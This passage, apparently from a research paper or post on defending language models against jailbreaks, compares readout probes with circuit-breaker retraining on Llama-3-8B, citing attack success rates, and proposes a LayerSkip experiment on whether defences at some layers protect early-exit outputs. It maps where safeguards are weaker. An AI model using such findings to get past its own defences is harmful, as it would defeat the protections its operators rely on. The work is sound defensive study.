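An operator with one fixed readout can place the defence below it instead of covering every depth, and measure both harmful answers and wrongful refusals at the readout. If the product writes no text, a probe at the readout is probably a better choice than a defence designed to produce refusals. Even in chat models, probes can come fairly close to the protection that retraining gives. Zou and colleagues compared a small MLP probe with circuit breakers, a retraining method, on Llama-3-8B, with both set to refuse about 6% of ordinary conversations. Attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time with the probe and 3.1% with circuit breakers. The attackers didn't know about the probe, so the 6.8% figure is probably too low.

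A direct test of coverage would need fairly little compute. Researchers could take a LayerSkip version of Llama, which can already produce readable text from its middle layers, freeze layers 1 to 9 and add circuit breakers at layers 10 and 20. They could then compare it with the undefended version at exits on layers 8, 16, 24 and 32. With the same prompt and random choices, the two models should produce identical answers when every token exits at layer 8. The results at layer 16 would show whether part of a defence gives partial protection or none.
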